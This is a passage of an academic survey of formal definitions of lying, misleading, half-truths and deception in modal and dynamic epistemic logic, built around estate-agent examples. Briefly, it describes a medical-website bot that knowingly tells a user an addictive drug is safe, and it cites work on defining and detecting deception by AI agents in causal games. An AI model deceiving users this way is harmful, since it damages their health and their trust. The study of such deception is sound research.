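The maxims assume that it is better to mislead with the truth than to lie, and several philosophers deny this. Jennifer Saul argues in *Just go ahead and lie* (2012) that, other things being equal, misleading is not morally preferable to lying. According to Webber (2023), her reasons are that the two need not differ in intention or outcome, or much in means, since both use the ordinary rules of conversation to produce a false belief. John's girlfriend would be no worse off if he had told her outright that his income was secure. Saul allows exceptions in special contexts, such as the witness box, according to Times Higher Education's review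 of her book *Lying, Misleading, & What is Said*. Clea Rees goes further in *Better lie!* and argues that misleading is generally worse, because a liar exploits only the hearer's willingness to accept what he asserts, while a misleader also exploits her willingness to work out what he must mean.

On the other side, Webber argues in *Liar!* that lying damages a speaker's credibility more than misleading does. People who catch a speaker misleading them have reason to distrust what he implies, but not what he asserts. If they catch him lying, they have reason to distrust both, because working out what he implies depends on assuming that he is cooperating, and a cooperative speaker does not assert falsehoods. Webber's example is a television interview in which Jeremy Paxman asked the former Home Secretary Michael Howard the same yes-or-no question twelve times. Howard's evasions made it obvious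 that he was trying to mislead, but he never gave a false answer. Webber thinks that this may even have made Howard's assertions more credible.

Webber ranks bullshit between lying and misleading, in line with the maxims. A hearer who has caught a bullshitter can no longer assume that he asserts only what he believes, but she can still assume that he does not assert what he disbelieves. She can therefore ask him whether he believes what he said, and he must either admit that he doesn't or become a liar. Frankfurt, by contrast, called bullshit a greater enemy of the truth than lies. Sakama and colleagues support their ranking with another remark of Frankfurt's, that people tolerate bullshit more readily than lies, but this only describes how people react and gives no reason to think they are right.

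Some moral arguments for the distinction do not depend on credibility. Berstler argues in *What's the Good of Language?* that language works because speakers keep to a convention of truthfulness. Unlike a misleader, a liar breaks this convention and so is unfair to the people who keep to it.

Webber's argument is the most relevant to a scale of trust, because it concerns what a hearer can still rely on after catching somebody in a deception. But it supports less than Sakama and colleagues want. John's half-truth is what we would expect both from a man who never lies and from one who lies whenever a half-truth won't work. Webber notes that a speaker caught only in misleading can still lie successfully later. To infer from John's half-truth that he can perhaps be trusted not to lie, we have to assume that he has some scruple or rule against lying, and we can't assume that about programs with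 different owners in a marketplace.

Webber does not say where withholding information belongs, but Lycan does in *The morality of deception*. He draws the main line in a different place from the maxims. He finds no good argument that lying is worse than deceiving by implication, but he sees a large difference between both of these and merely not revealing something. His ordering would put John next to the liar at the untrusted end and leave the trusted end to the estate agent who just keeps quiet about the neighbours. The formulas give Lycan some support, because John withholds the fact that his income will be unstable and also makes a statement designed to convince his girlfriend of the opposite. Sakama and colleagues prefer the half-truth because John believes the statement, but he chose it for the false conclusion she would draw from it.

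## Formal definitions of deception

John has told his girlfriend a half-truth whether or not she concludes that his income will be stable, but he has deceived her only if his remark led her to that conclusion. Sakama and colleagues point out that their definitions of lying, bullshit, withholding information and half-truths depend only on the speaker, whereas deception also requires a result in the hearer's mind that is linked to something the deceiver did.

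Deception is harder to define than lying because it requires a causal link between what the deceiver says and what the hearer believes. BIC can express that the estate agent told the customer the flat was renovated and that she believes it (C_ab p ∧ B_b p), but not that she believes it because he told her. The same formula would be true if a misinformed friend had already convinced her.

### Making somebody believe something

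The oldest definitions get the link from the operator E_a, "a brings it about that". Firozabadi, Tan and Lee (1998) were looking for ways to rule out fraud in trade procedures. They treated fraud as breaking an obligation while deceiving somebody into thinking one has kept it, as when a seller sends a forged shipping document for goods that never left the warehouse. Heidenreich lists their four formulas for the deception:

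- B_a ¬p ∧ E_a B_b p
- ¬B_a p ∧ E_a B_b p
- B_a ¬p ∧ H_a B_b p
- ¬B_a p ∧ H_a B_b p

H_a p means that agent a tries to bring about p, whether or not a succeeds. Under the formulas with H, the estate agent deceived the carpenter about the parquet, even though the carpenter saw through him at once. Heidenreich rejects the formulas for that reason, and Sakama and colleagues call them attempted deception. Firozabadi, Tan and Lee included failed attempts on purpose, which is reasonable if the aim is to catch dishonest traders before they succeed.

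The formulas with E do better. E_a B_b p implies B_b p, so they hold only if the deception succeeds. They don't require a statement, so they cover an estate agent whose manner alone convinces the customer that he is an expert. They also exclude cases where a friend convinced her instead.

Heidenreich still finds both intention and evidence missing. He is right about intention, since E_a B_b p can be true by accident, as when a forgotten paint tin causes the belief. He is only half right about evidence, because the evidence condition requires the belief to come from the deceiver and to come by way of evidence, and E ensures only the first. For example, E_a B_b p is true even if Andrew makes Ben believe in English vampires by operating on Ben's brain. Sakama and colleagues similarly object that the formulas leave out the means by which the belief is produced.

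None of the four formulas requires p to be false. This omission matters for deception in general, but it hardly matters in a fraud, where "the goods have been shipped" is false because the seller has broken his obligation.

The operator E also makes one simple result depend on a disputed principle. Suppose the estate agent deceives the customer about p in the sense of B_a ¬p ∧ E_a B_b p, and also convinces her of q, that the flat is near the station, which he believes. It seems obvious that he has deceived her about p ∧ q. The proof goes as follows:

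1. B_a ¬p implies B_a ¬(p ∧ q), because belief is closed under consequence.
2. E_a B_b p and E_a B_b q are true. If an agent who brings about two things also brings about both together, then E_a(B_b p ∧ B_b q) is true.
3. Believing p and believing q is equivalent to believing p ∧ q, so E_a B_b(p ∧ q) is true.

Step 2 uses the principle that Troquard leaves out of his logic of agency. Without it, the estate agent might have deceived her about the renovation but not about the renovation and the station together.

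Jones and Firozabadi (2001) added the missing evidence in the form of a signal with an agreed meaning. Let m be "the flat has a certificate of renovation", so that E_a m means that the estate agent issues one. He deceives the customer about p when

¬B_a p ∧ E_a B_b E_a m ∧ (((E_a m ⇒_s O p) ∧ B_b E_a m) → B_b p)

O p means that p ought to be the case. X ⇒_s Y means that X counts as Y in the institution s, just as getting a card from a university counts as being a student. So the estate agent makes the customer believe that he has issued a certificate. In the property trade, issuing one counts as a sign that the flat should already be renovated, and the customer believes that it is.

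Heidenreich thinks that the formula lacks only the intention condition and calls this a minor problem, since philosophers dispute that condition anyway. He also thinks that the formula includes the success condition, but it does so only if the rule about certificates exists. If nothing in s gives the certificate this meaning, E_a m ⇒_s O p is false. The long conditional is then true whatever the customer believes, so the estate agent can count as having deceived a customer who was not misled. Adding E_a m ⇒_s O p as a separate condition would fix this.

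A second fault, which is harder to repair, is that the formula requires the customer to believe that the estate agent produced the sign. This suits certificates but excludes planted evidence, which usually works only if the victim doesn't know where it came from. An estate agent who plants paint tins in the hall, for example, wants the customer to think that decorators left them there. The formula also handles the expert manner badly. A professional badge may have an agreed meaning, but a good suit has none, so the repair for the first fault excludes the suit. Without that repair, the formula covers the suit even when it impresses nobody.

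### Definitions that include an intention

Georg Meggle (2000) used a variant of BIC. In his definition of successful deception, m is whatever the deceiver communicates, which may be p itself or something else:

I_a B_b p ∧ B_a ¬p ∧ C_ab m ∧ B_a(C_ab m → B_b p) ∧ (C_ab m → B_b p)

The estate agent wants the customer to believe that the parquet is of high quality, so he remarks that it is shining. He thinks the remark will convince her, and he is right. Heidenreich reads the formula's last two conditions as the evidence and its success. His only objection is that the formula requires communication, so it excludes deception by other means.

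The arrows are too weak for that. C_ab m is true, so C_ab m → B_b p adds only that B_b p is true. By the bridge axioms of BIC, the estate agent also believes that he has communicated m, so B_a(C_ab m → B_b p) adds only B_a B_b p. The whole definition reduces to

I_a B_b p ∧ B_a ¬p ∧ C_ab m ∧ B_a B_b p ∧ B_b p

Nothing in Meggle's definition connects m with the customer's belief. If a friend has already told her that the parquet is excellent, and the estate agent knows this and is pleased, he can deceive her in Meggle's sense by saying "good morning". The reduced formula also requires a deceiver to believe he has succeeded, so an estate agent who tells a good lie but isn't sure that it worked does not count as a deceiver.

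O'Neill left out the communication altogether:

I_a B_b p ∧ B_a ¬p ∧ B_b p

O'Neill's formula covers the expert manner, but it also covers cases in which the supposed deceiver does nothing. Suppose the estate agent intends to convince the customer that the flat is renovated, but a misinformed friend tells her so before he can reach her. The formula is then true, although the estate agent has not yet said or done anything. Sakama and colleagues call this "rather odd", but the problem seems more serious than that.

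Heidenreich reports that O'Neill then presents lying as a kind of deception. Replacing p with B_a p in the definition gives I_a B_b B_a p ∧ B_a ¬B_a p ∧ B_b B_a p, which is deception about what the speaker believes. A lie in O'Neill's sense always meets the first two conditions, the intention and the speaker's belief that he does not believe p. It may not meet the third, B_b B_a p, because the hearer may recognise the attempt and not be deceived. A lie is therefore at least an attempt at this kind of deception.

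Replacing B_b p with E_a B_b p in O'Neill's definition excludes the friend's case, but not cases where the agent brings about the intended belief by accident. Suppose the estate agent is still planning his speech when the customer notices the paint tin he forgot in the hall and draws her own conclusion. He intended her belief and brought it about, but not by carrying out his plan.

Sakama, Caminada and Herzig's definition of deception from 2010 is the formula that Sakama later relabelled as half-truth. In full, with p for the statement and q for the false conclusion, it is

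C_ab p ∧ B_a p ∧ I_a B_b p ∧ B_a B_b(p ∧ ¬B_b ¬q → q) ∧ B_a ¬B_b ¬q ∧ B_a ¬q ∧ I_a B_b q

Relabelling the formula was right for two reasons. All seven parts concern what a communicates, believes or intends, so b need not end up believing anything. The part B_a p also means that nobody can deceive by lying.

### Commission and omission

In another 2010 paper, Sakama and Caminada tried to list every form of deception, following Chisholm and Feehan. A deceiver may act by commission, which here means telling b that p while believing ¬p, or by omission, which means believing ¬p and not telling b that ¬p. Either can affect b's beliefs in four ways. The formulas use E_a and a companion operator, F_a, which means that a lets something remain as it was.

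| Result | What happens to b | By telling her p | By not telling her ¬p |
|---|---|---|---|
| E_a B_b p | She comes to believe p. | He says the flat is renovated, and she believes him. | He does not mention that it isn't, and she concludes that it is. |
| F_a B_b p | She goes on believing p. | She was starting to have doubts, and he reassures her. | She already thinks it is renovated, and he lets her. |
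| E_a ¬B_b ¬p | She stops believing ¬p. | She had heard that it was unrenovated, and now she isn't sure. | She had heard the same, and his failure to confirm it makes her doubt it. |
| F_a ¬B_b ¬p | She goes on not believing ¬p. | His assurance stops her from finding out. | She never finds out, because he doesn't bring it up. |

Heidenreich prints each form with a plain arrow. Deceiving by telling b something new is

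B_a ¬p ∧ C_ab p → E_a B_b p

and the corresponding omission is

B_a ¬p ∧ ¬C_ab ¬p → E_a B_b p

If these were ordinary conditionals, the definitions would be useless, because anyone would satisfy them whenever the antecedent was false. An estate agent who says nothing makes C_ab p false, so he would satisfy all four forms of deception by commission. One who sincerely believes that the flat is renovated makes B_a ¬p false, so he would satisfy all eight forms. The conditional for omission would also imply the one for commission, since by axiom D anyone who communicates p does not communicate ¬p. Everyone who deceived by omission would then also have deceived by commission.

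The arrow in the original was almost certainly causal. In their later paper, Sakama and colleagues use an operator ⇒ for "has as a consequence", with the axiom (X ⇒ Y) → (X ∧ Y), and cite Sakama and Caminada's paper for the formal properties of this "causality operator". If ⇒ replaces the plain arrow, both sides must be true. A silent estate agent then satisfies none of the forms of deception by commission, and a sincere one satisfies none of the eight forms.

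This also affects whether the definitions meet the evidence condition, the only one that Heidenreich thinks they lack. In the forms of commission, the customer believes p because the estate agent tells her p, and testimony is evidence. In the forms of omission, he gives her no evidence, and she relies on what she has noticed or assumed herself. It is hard to see how any definition could strictly meet the evidence condition and still count pure omissions as deception.

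The estate agent's expert manner falls under omission, because he does not tell the customer that he is a beginner. But under the formula, her belief then results from his silence, when in fact his clothes and confident tone mostly caused it.

Four of the eight forms leave b without a belief in ¬p instead of giving her a belief in p. Chisholm and Feehan count this as deception, but Mahon does not. Heidenreich notes that every form also has a version with the intention I_a B_b p, but that intention doesn't fit these four, which would need I_a ¬B_b ¬p. The husband who hides the news of the earthquake wants his wife to be ignorant, not mistaken, so the version with I_a B_b p excludes him.

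The following table lists Heidenreich's verdicts alongside the results of working through the formulas. All the definitions involve a particular hearer, and none requires her belief to be false.

| Definition | a intends b's belief | b ends up believing | The belief comes from what a did | Covers the expert manner | Faults according to Heidenreich |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firozabadi, Tan and Lee, with E | no | yes | yes, by any means | yes | no intention, no evidence |
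| Firozabadi, Tan and Lee, with H | no | no | no | yes, even if it fails | no intention, no evidence, no success |
| Jones and Firozabadi | no | only if the sign has an agreed meaning | yes, if it has that meaning | only if the manner has an agreed meaning | no intention |
| Meggle | yes | yes | no | only if a manner can communicate | requires a statement |
| O'Neill | yes | yes | no | yes | no evidence |
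| Sakama, Caminada and Herzig, 2010 | yes | no | no | no | no success, requires a statement that a believes |
| Sakama and Caminada, with a causal arrow | optional | in four of the eight forms | yes for commission, doubtful for omission | as an omission | no evidence |

Heidenreich concludes that no definition is complete. He finds that the definitions by Jones and Firozabadi, Meggle, and Sakama and Caminada come closest, each missing one condition. By Heidenreich's own account, O'Neill's definition also misses only one condition, the same one as Sakama and Caminada's. Perhaps he left O'Neill's out because a definition that lets people deceive without doing anything is plainly wrong. If so, counting missing conditions is a poor way to compare definitions.

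### Deception as a consequence of dishonesty

In their later paper, Sakama and colleagues use the causal operator to turn their definitions of dishonesty into definitions of deception:

- Deception by lying: Lie_ab(p) ⇒ B_b p
- Deception by bullshitting: I-BS_ab(p) ⇒ B_b p
- Deception by withholding information: WI_ab(p) ⇒ B_b ¬p
- Deception by half-truth: HT_ab(p, q) ⇒ B_b q

By the axiom for ⇒, deception by lying implies both that a lies and that b believes him. If b already believed p, the lie may sustain her belief rather than create it. A lie that does neither is a failed attempt to deceive. This definition separates lying from its effect more clearly than any other in the literature, because lying depends only on the speaker and the operator represents the lie's effect on b's belief.

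Much therefore depends on the operator, which Sakama and colleagues only sketch. They take X ⇒ Y to be true at a world when Y is true at every world in a selected set of worlds where X is true. For this to agree with the axiom, X must also be true at the original world. Otherwise X ⇒ ⊤ would be true for every X, and by the axiom every X would be true.

Even then, the selection contains only worlds where X is true, which is not enough for causation. Suppose the customer watched builders at work in the flat next door and mistook it for this one, so she would believe this flat is renovated whatever the estate agent told her. She believes it at every selected world where he lies, so her belief counts as a consequence of his lie, although the lie made no difference. To exclude this case, the truth condition would have to refer to worlds where he doesn't lie. The operator E comes a little closer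 to this, since nobody can bring about a logical truth.

Deception by withholding information raises a different difficulty. Sakama and colleagues describe deception as succeeding when the hearer's beliefs come to match the speaker's intention. But someone who withholds p from a hearer b intends only that b not believe p, whereas the definition requires b to believe ¬p. Suppose a husband keeps the news of an earthquake from his wife. If she stays ignorant of it, his plan has worked and he has not deceived her, which is Mahon's view of the case. If she concludes from his silence that there was no earthquake, he has deceived her by accident.

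These definitions can classify the estate agent's expert manner in two ways, and neither fits well. Communication in BIC need not be linguistic, so dressing as an expert may count as communicating "I am an expert". If it does, the estate agent deceives by lying, though most philosophers deny that he lies. If it does not, he deceives by withholding the fact that he is a beginner, and the definition again attributes the deception to his silence, although it is his suit that misleads.

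Sakama and colleagues introduce deception as causing a false belief, but none of their four formulas requires the hearer's resulting belief to be false. Under these formulas, Ibbieta deceived the guards about where Gris was because he lied and they believed him, even though their resulting belief was true. Adding ¬p to the formulas for deception by lying and by bullshitting would make them require a false belief. The formula for deception by withholding would need p, and the one for deception by half-truth would need ¬q.

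### Deliberate effects

The forgotten paint tin is a problem for any definition that requires an intention and a result but no connection between them. In *A Deliberate BIAT Logic for Modeling Manipulations* (BIAT stands for "brings it about that"), Leturc and Bonnet (2020) combine the intention and the result in a single operator. They were defining manipulation, which they understand as deliberately using somebody as an instrument while concealing this from the victim.

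Leturc and Bonnet's logic has one operator for everything an agent's actions lead to, including side effects, and another, written here as E^d_a, for what the agent deliberately brings about. In one of their examples, a driver crashes his car on purpose to claim the insurance, and somebody dies. An earlier logic by Lorini and Sartor treats anything an agent brings about as deliberate unless it was bound to happen anyway, so the driver also deliberately caused the death. Leturc and Bonnet avoid this by not closing E^d_a under consequence, which means that an agent who deliberately brings something about does not necessarily deliberately bring about everything that follows from it. The operator does not even distribute over "and". In their example, someone who deliberately eats a hazelnut cake does not deliberately eat the dough and deliberately eat the hazelnuts.

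With this operator one can write a definition that meets nearly all of Heidenreich's conditions:

B_a ¬p ∧ E^d_a B_b p

The definition does not require a statement, and it counts an act as deception only if the act succeeds. It counts the case of the expert manner as deception and excludes the case of the paint tin. It does well except that it still includes the case of Andrew and the brain operation and does not require p to be false.

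The axioms for E^d_a cause a less obvious problem. Leturc and Bonnet assume that agents know what they are deliberately bringing about. With K_a for "a knows that", this means that a deceiver always knows he has succeeded:

1. E^d_a B_b p implies K_a E^d_a B_b p.
2. What an agent deliberately brings about is the case, so E^d_a B_b p → B_b p is a theorem, and a knows every theorem.
3. Knowledge is closed under consequence, so K_a B_b p is true.

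In this logic, an estate agent who publishes a false advertisement and never hears from its readers has not deliberately deceived any of them, however many believed it. He also knows that he has not, because under a matching axiom agents know what they do not deliberately bring about. The assumption that agents know what they deliberately bring about is plausible for crashing a car, where the driver can see the result, but other people's beliefs are much harder to observe.

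Deceivers usually care less about what their victim believes than about what the victim does as a result. *Influencing Choices by Changing Beliefs* (Bonnet, Leturc and colleagues, 2021) extends the analysis to choices. In its example, a bot on a medical website tells John, who has back pain, that a drug removes all pain without causing dependency, although the bot knows that the drug is addictive. John believes the bot, buys the drug and takes it. When his wife Ann finds out, she removes the pills from the closet, and he stops taking them.

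Both the bot and Ann influence what John does, but only the bot does so by changing his beliefs. Its suggestion changes no material facts. Ann's action changes whether John has the drug and so takes away one of his options, which Bonnet and colleagues call regimentation. To represent this difference, their logic includes beliefs, actions, the effects of actions, and the outcomes that an agent likes or dislikes. If the bot knows that the drug is addictive, John's belief that it isn't must be false, because nobody can know a falsehood. Most of the modal definitions don't require the deceived agent's belief to be false.

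Their informal description of deceptive persuaders is broader than the example, since it includes those who induce people to do things they will regret as well as those who present fake information. An accurate cigarette advertisement can lead to regret without giving anyone a false belief.

### Causing a false belief

A definition that requires the victim's belief to be false has to refer to the facts as well as to two people's minds. *A Causal Theory of Speech Acts* separates the facts from the speaker's mind by calling a speech act trustful if what the speaker says is true, and truthful if the speaker believes it. Ibbieta's remark was trustful but untruthful. When the estate agent repeats an error from the owner's brochure in good faith, the statement is truthful but not trustful. The theory consists of causal relations between speech acts, agents' beliefs and the truth of sentences, and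 one can translate it into a logic program that computes what a hearer will believe.

Epistemic causal logic, a later system of the same type, applies this approach to deception, understood as an act that causes somebody else to have a false belief. It distinguishes four types:

- In deception by lying, the speaker disbelieves what he says.
- In deception by bluffing, he has no belief about it either way.
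- In deception by truthful telling, he believes it.
- In deception by omission, he says nothing.

The definition requires the belief to be false, so Ibbieta did not deceive the guards about Gris. Mahon also holds this. A speaker who says something meets the evidence condition, because his utterance causes the belief. But the classification has no separate type for the expert manner. It again puts the estate agent under omission, because he says nothing about his experience.

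Intention is not part of these four types, and intentional deception is a separate notion. Truthful telling is therefore a large category. It includes Steffi, who accidentally misled Paul about the talk on Lewis, and the estate agent with the brochure, because both believe what they say and cause a false belief. It also includes John's half-truth, which differs from the other two cases only in his intention.

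The logic also covers indirect deception, where false information passes from one person to another. Suppose the owner lies to the estate agent about the renovation, and the estate agent believes him and tells the customer. If deception only requires causing a false belief, the estate agent deceives the customer by truthful telling, and the owner deceives her too, without ever speaking to her. If deception also requires intention, the estate agent does not deceive her, but the owner does if he meant the false information to reach her. Definitions built on Lie_ab(p) do not count the owner as deceiving the customer, because he told her nothing.

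Another group of causal definitions avoids operators for belief and intention. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, argue that there was no overarching theory of deception for learning agents in games, and introduce a functional one. A structural causal game is a diagram of variables, some of which are the agents' decisions. Arrows show which variables causally affect which others and what information each agent has when deciding.

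*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) gives a definition of deception in such games. In the letters used here, a deceives b about p if

1. a intentionally causes b's decision,
2. b has a false belief about p, and
3. a does not believe p.

Beliefs and intentions here are patterns of behaviour. An agent believes p if it acts as though p were true and would act differently if it could observe that p was false. For example, a customer believes that a flat is renovated if she pays the price of a renovated flat and would have offered less had she known it was not.

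The definition requires the belief to be false and doesn't require a statement, so it covers the expert manner without modification, provided the estate agent really is a beginner. Its weakness is again the causal link, because the deceiver has to cause the decision but none of the three conditions requires him to cause the belief. Suppose a friend has convinced the customer that the flat is renovated, and the estate agent, who knows it isn't, gets her to buy by lowering the price. All three conditions are met, since he intentionally caused her decision and she has a false belief that he does not share. He may have withheld something from her, but he did not deceive her into believing that the flat was renovated.

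### Deceiving oneself

Most of these formulas still make sense when a and b are the same agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* describes two paradoxes in such cases. The static paradox is that a self-deceiver seems to need contradictory beliefs, ¬p as deceiver and p as victim. The dynamic paradox is that he must intend to deceive himself without that intention making the deception fail.

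BIC turns the static paradox into a short proof. Suppose that a deceives himself by lying, so that Lie_aa(p) ⇒ B_a p.

1. By the axiom for ⇒, Lie_aa(p) and B_a p are both true.
2. Lie_aa(p) includes B_a ¬p.
3. Axiom D rules out believing both p and ¬p.

The proof does not use rational balance, the assumption that people don't try to give up their own beliefs. Without that assumption, a person can lie to himself but can never succeed. Self-deception by withholding information or by half-truth fails for the same reason. Bullshitting oneself into a belief fails even without axiom D, because it requires both ¬B_a p and B_a p. O'Neill's and Meggle's definitions also exclude self-deception, as do Firozabadi, Tan and Lee's formulas with E.

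In epistemic causal logic, each belief has a time, so an agent can believe ¬p on Monday and p on Friday without contradiction. A man who writes "renovated in May" in his own diary, forgets that he made it up and later trusts the entry has therefore caused himself to have a false belief. The philosopher Brian McLaughlin calls cases like this self-induced deception. The diary works because the man forgets the trick. People usually mean something rather different by fooling oneself, such as insisting that one's drinking is under control while carefully avoiding any test of it, which involves no forgetting.

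Andrew Jones, one of the authors of the definition with certificates, describes several forms of self-deception consistently in another way, by using KD as the logic of belief. This drops axioms 4 and 5, so people can be wrong about their own beliefs. For example, the estate agent could believe that the flat is unrenovated and also believe that he believes it is renovated, B_a ¬p ∧ B_a B_a p. In KD this is consistent. With axiom 5 it is not:

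1. Suppose that B_a B_a p is true and B_a p is false.
2. By axiom 5, B_a ¬B_a p is true, which together with B_a B_a p violates D. So B_a B_a p implies B_a p.
3. But B_a p together with B_a ¬p also violates D.

Being wrong about one's own mind is a more recognisable kind of self-deception than the diary example, but a logic that allows it can lose the result that liars believe they are lying. The proof of that result uses axiom 4 to get from B_a ¬p to B_a B_a ¬p. KD lacks axiom 4, so in KD an agent can lie to somebody else without believing he is lying.

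## Lies as events that change what the hearer believes

BIC can describe an estate agent telling a lie, but not how the customer's beliefs change on hearing it. Dynamic epistemic logic describes this change by treating an announcement as an event that turns one model of people's beliefs into another, so a formula can be false before the event and true after it. Logicians first designed it for true announcements. To cover lies, they had to let events produce false beliefs.

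In *On the Logic of Lying*, van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and colleagues describe lies told by a speaker who is not part of the model. In another paper, van Ditmarsch adds lies that one agent in the model tells another. Both papers describe a liar as intending to be believed, but leave that intention out of the logic to concentrate on the hearer.

### The flat before and after the lie

In the two-world model of the flat, the actual world is w2, where the flat is unrenovated. The customer has no opinion on p, but she thinks the estate agent has a correct one.

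When agent a announces p, van Ditmarsch's rule keeps every world and all of a's arrows. It deletes each of b's arrows that leads to a world where a does not believe p. In the example of the flat, it deletes all of b's arrows to w2.

| World | The flat | a's arrows, before and after | b's arrows before | b's arrows after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | renovated (p) | w1 | w1 and w2 | w1 |
| w2 (actual) | not renovated (¬p) | w2 | w1 and w2 | w1 |

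At w2 the customer now believes that the flat is renovated and that the estate agent believes so too, but the agent still believes that it is not. None of the customer's arrows lead to w2, the actual world, so she has ruled it out. The usual logic of true announcements deletes the worlds where the announcement is false. After a lie, that would delete the actual world, so a logic of lying deletes arrows instead.

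Honest statements, lies and bluffs all change the hearer's arrows in the same way. They differ only in their preconditions, that is, in what has to be true of the speaker beforehand:

- a tells b honestly that p: B_a p
- a lies to b that p: B_a ¬p
- a bluffs to b that p: ¬B_a p ∧ ¬B_a ¬p

A bluff is what Sakama and colleagues call bullshit. Van Ditmarsch considered also requiring that the hearer of a lie think p possible, or that the liar believe the hearer does. He decided against it because liars often don't know whether a hearer is still open to persuasion.

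The rule is simpler when the speaker is outside the model. This speaker sees the whole model and is never wrong, so he lies exactly when he says something false. He cannot bluff or tell the truth by accident the way Ibbieta did. Van Ditmarsch compares him to the devil. Van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and colleagues use him to represent the source of public propaganda, such as the fake citizens' group that Philip Morris set up in 1993 to discredit a report on passive smoking.

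The estate agent's lie needs a separate rule for the speaker, because it can't be reduced to a lie from outside in which the devil falsely announces "the estate agent believes that the flat is renovated". That announcement would have the right effect on the customer, but the estate agent would hear it too. His only arrow from w2 leads to w2, where the announcement is false, so he would lose that arrow and his beliefs would become inconsistent.

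### What the hearer has to believe beforehand

Let [lie_a p]q mean that q is true after a lies to b that p, and let [honest_a p]q mean the same for an honest announcement. If a is not in a position to make the announcement, the formula counts as true. The following axiom describes what the hearer believes after a lie:

[lie_a p] B_b q ↔ (B_a ¬p → B_b [honest_a p] q)

Suppose a believes ¬p and can therefore lie to b by announcing p. After the lie, b believes q if and only if she already believed that q would be true after an honest announcement of p, because she takes the lie for an honest announcement.

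It is called a reduction axiom because it moves the announcement operator further inside the formula. Together with similar axioms for "not", "and" and the speaker's own beliefs, it eventually removes the operator altogether. To find out when a lie on p convinces the hearer of p, put p in place of q:

1. The axiom gives [lie_a p] B_b p ↔ (B_a ¬p → B_b [honest_a p] p).
2. Talking about the flat does not renovate it, and a can honestly announce p only if he believes p. So [honest_a p] p is equivalent to B_a p → p.
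3. Therefore [lie_a p] B_b p ↔ (B_a ¬p → B_b(B_a p → p)).

The lie works exactly when the customer already believes that if the estate agent thinks the flat is renovated, he is right. This is one half of what Liau calls cautious trust. The other half is that the agent would say the flat is renovated only if he believed it, and the rule for deleting arrows already assumes this. So in this logic, an attempt to deceive a hearer about whether the speaker believes what he says never fails, but an attempt to deceive her about whether what he says is true may fail.

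A program can use these axioms to work out from the hearer's current beliefs whether a lie would succeed, which it cannot do with BIC. But it needs to know what the hearer thinks of the speaker.

### Hearers who already disagree

Suppose the customer already believes that the flat is unrenovated, because a friend has shown her photographs of the old kitchen. All her arrows then lead to w2. When the estate agent says that the flat is renovated, the rule deletes all of these arrows. An agent with no arrows believes everything, so the customer now believes both that the flat is renovated and that it is not, and axiom D no longer holds of her.

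Van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and colleagues prove that a lie from outside the model makes the hearer's beliefs inconsistent exactly when she already believed the opposite. If the liar is in the model, her beliefs become inconsistent exactly when she already believed that he does not believe what he is saying. A customer who disbelieves a seller's claim but thinks he may have made an honest mistake keeps her arrows to the worlds where he has, and concludes that he is mistaken.

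The same paper presents its result as support for Hannah Arendt's warning that constant lying in politics destroys people's sense of what is true. But Arendt was describing cynics who refuse to believe anything, while the hearer in this result believes everything. A true announcement has the same effect on a hearer who wrongly believes the opposite, so the problem is her credulity.

Van Ditmarsch therefore distinguishes three types of hearer. In the table, b takes the estate agent to be right about flats.

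| Hearer | If b had no opinion on p | If b already believed ¬p |
|---|---|---|
| Credulous | She believes p. | She believes everything. |
| Sceptical | She believes p. | She goes on believing ¬p. |
| Belief-revising | She believes p. | She gives up ¬p and believes p. |

A sceptical hearer rejects anything that contradicts what she already believes. The speaker may not know whether she has rejected it, which is more realistic than the credulous version, where every liar is certain that the hearer thinks he is sincere. The number of cases grows quickly with several hearers. If a couple view the flat and hear a public announcement, there are seven cases to distinguish, depending on whether the announcement is true and which of them already believe the opposite. A partner who rejects the announcement may still come to think that the other one believes it.

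Representing hearers who revise their beliefs requires a richer model, such as the plausibility models of Alexandru Baltag and Sonja Smets. In these models, each agent ranks the worlds she has not ruled out and believes whatever is true at the most plausible ones. The customer with the photographs initially ranks w2 above w1. When she hears that the flat is renovated, she moves w1 to the top and comes to believe p. She has not ruled out w2, so if she later finds the old kitchen still in place, she can change her mind again without contradiction.

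In van Ditmarsch's account, she also ranks what the estate agent may have been doing, with honesty most plausible, bluffing less plausible and lying least plausible. So if she discovers that the flat is unrenovated, she will conclude that he made an honest mistake if she can, that he was bluffing if she can't, and that he was lying only if she can conclude neither.

The hearer's ranking of events takes priority over her earlier ranking of the worlds, which makes her too easy to persuade. Suppose the estate agent tells her that the flat is renovated, then that it isn't, then that it is. After the second statement, she decides that he lied the first time and is honest now. After the third, she decides that the second was the lie. In his introduction, van Ditmarsch describes the film *The Invention of Lying*, in which people behave this way. He leaves for future work how hearers should adapt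 to the number of lies they have already detected.

### Statements that change their own truth

The estate agent tells the customer, "The flat is renovated, and you don't believe it yet." If she trusts him, she comes to believe that the flat is renovated, which makes the second half of his sentence false. She then believes that the sentence was true when he said it, but not that it is still true. Van Ditmarsch counts such a lie as successful if she ends up believing that the flat is renovated. Given such sentences, he finds it strange that Sakama and colleagues do not treat lying as an event.

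Their definition has trouble with the example because Lie_ab(p ∧ ¬B_b p) requires a to intend that b believe p ∧ ¬B_b p. For b this is a Moore sentence, which she cannot consistently believe. An agent in BIC cannot intend a contradiction, so the estate agent cannot tell this lie about truth, although it would be easy to tell in real life.

Believing a lie can also make it true. Suppose he says, "Either this flat is renovated or you think it is." The flat is unrenovated and she has no opinion, so the sentence is false and he knows it. If she believes him, she keeps only her arrows to w1 and so believes that the flat is renovated, which makes the sentence true. Ågotnes, van Ditmarsch and Wang have analysed such statements, which they call true lies, according to the 2020 review by van Ditmarsch and colleagues.

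A true lie differs from Ibbieta's statement about Gris, which was already true when he made it. Anyone who thinks a lie must be false has to specify that it must be false when it is told. The customer is deceived about the flat in any case.

A lie can also become true later in a conversation, as in van Ditmarsch's main example. Anne and Bill each have a whole number, zero or higher, and both know that the numbers differ by one. Anne has 2, so she thinks Bill has 1 or 3. Bill has 3, so he thinks Anne has 2 or 4.

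1. Anne says truthfully that she doesn't know Bill's number.
2. Bill lies that he knows hers. This would be true if he had 1, because he would have been choosing between 0 and 2, and with 0 she would have known his number.
3. Anne believes him, concludes that he has 1, and says that she knows his number. She is honest but mistaken.
4. Bill works out that she has 2, because if she had 4 she could not have believed him.

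Bill now knows Anne's number, as he had claimed.

### Liar's Dice

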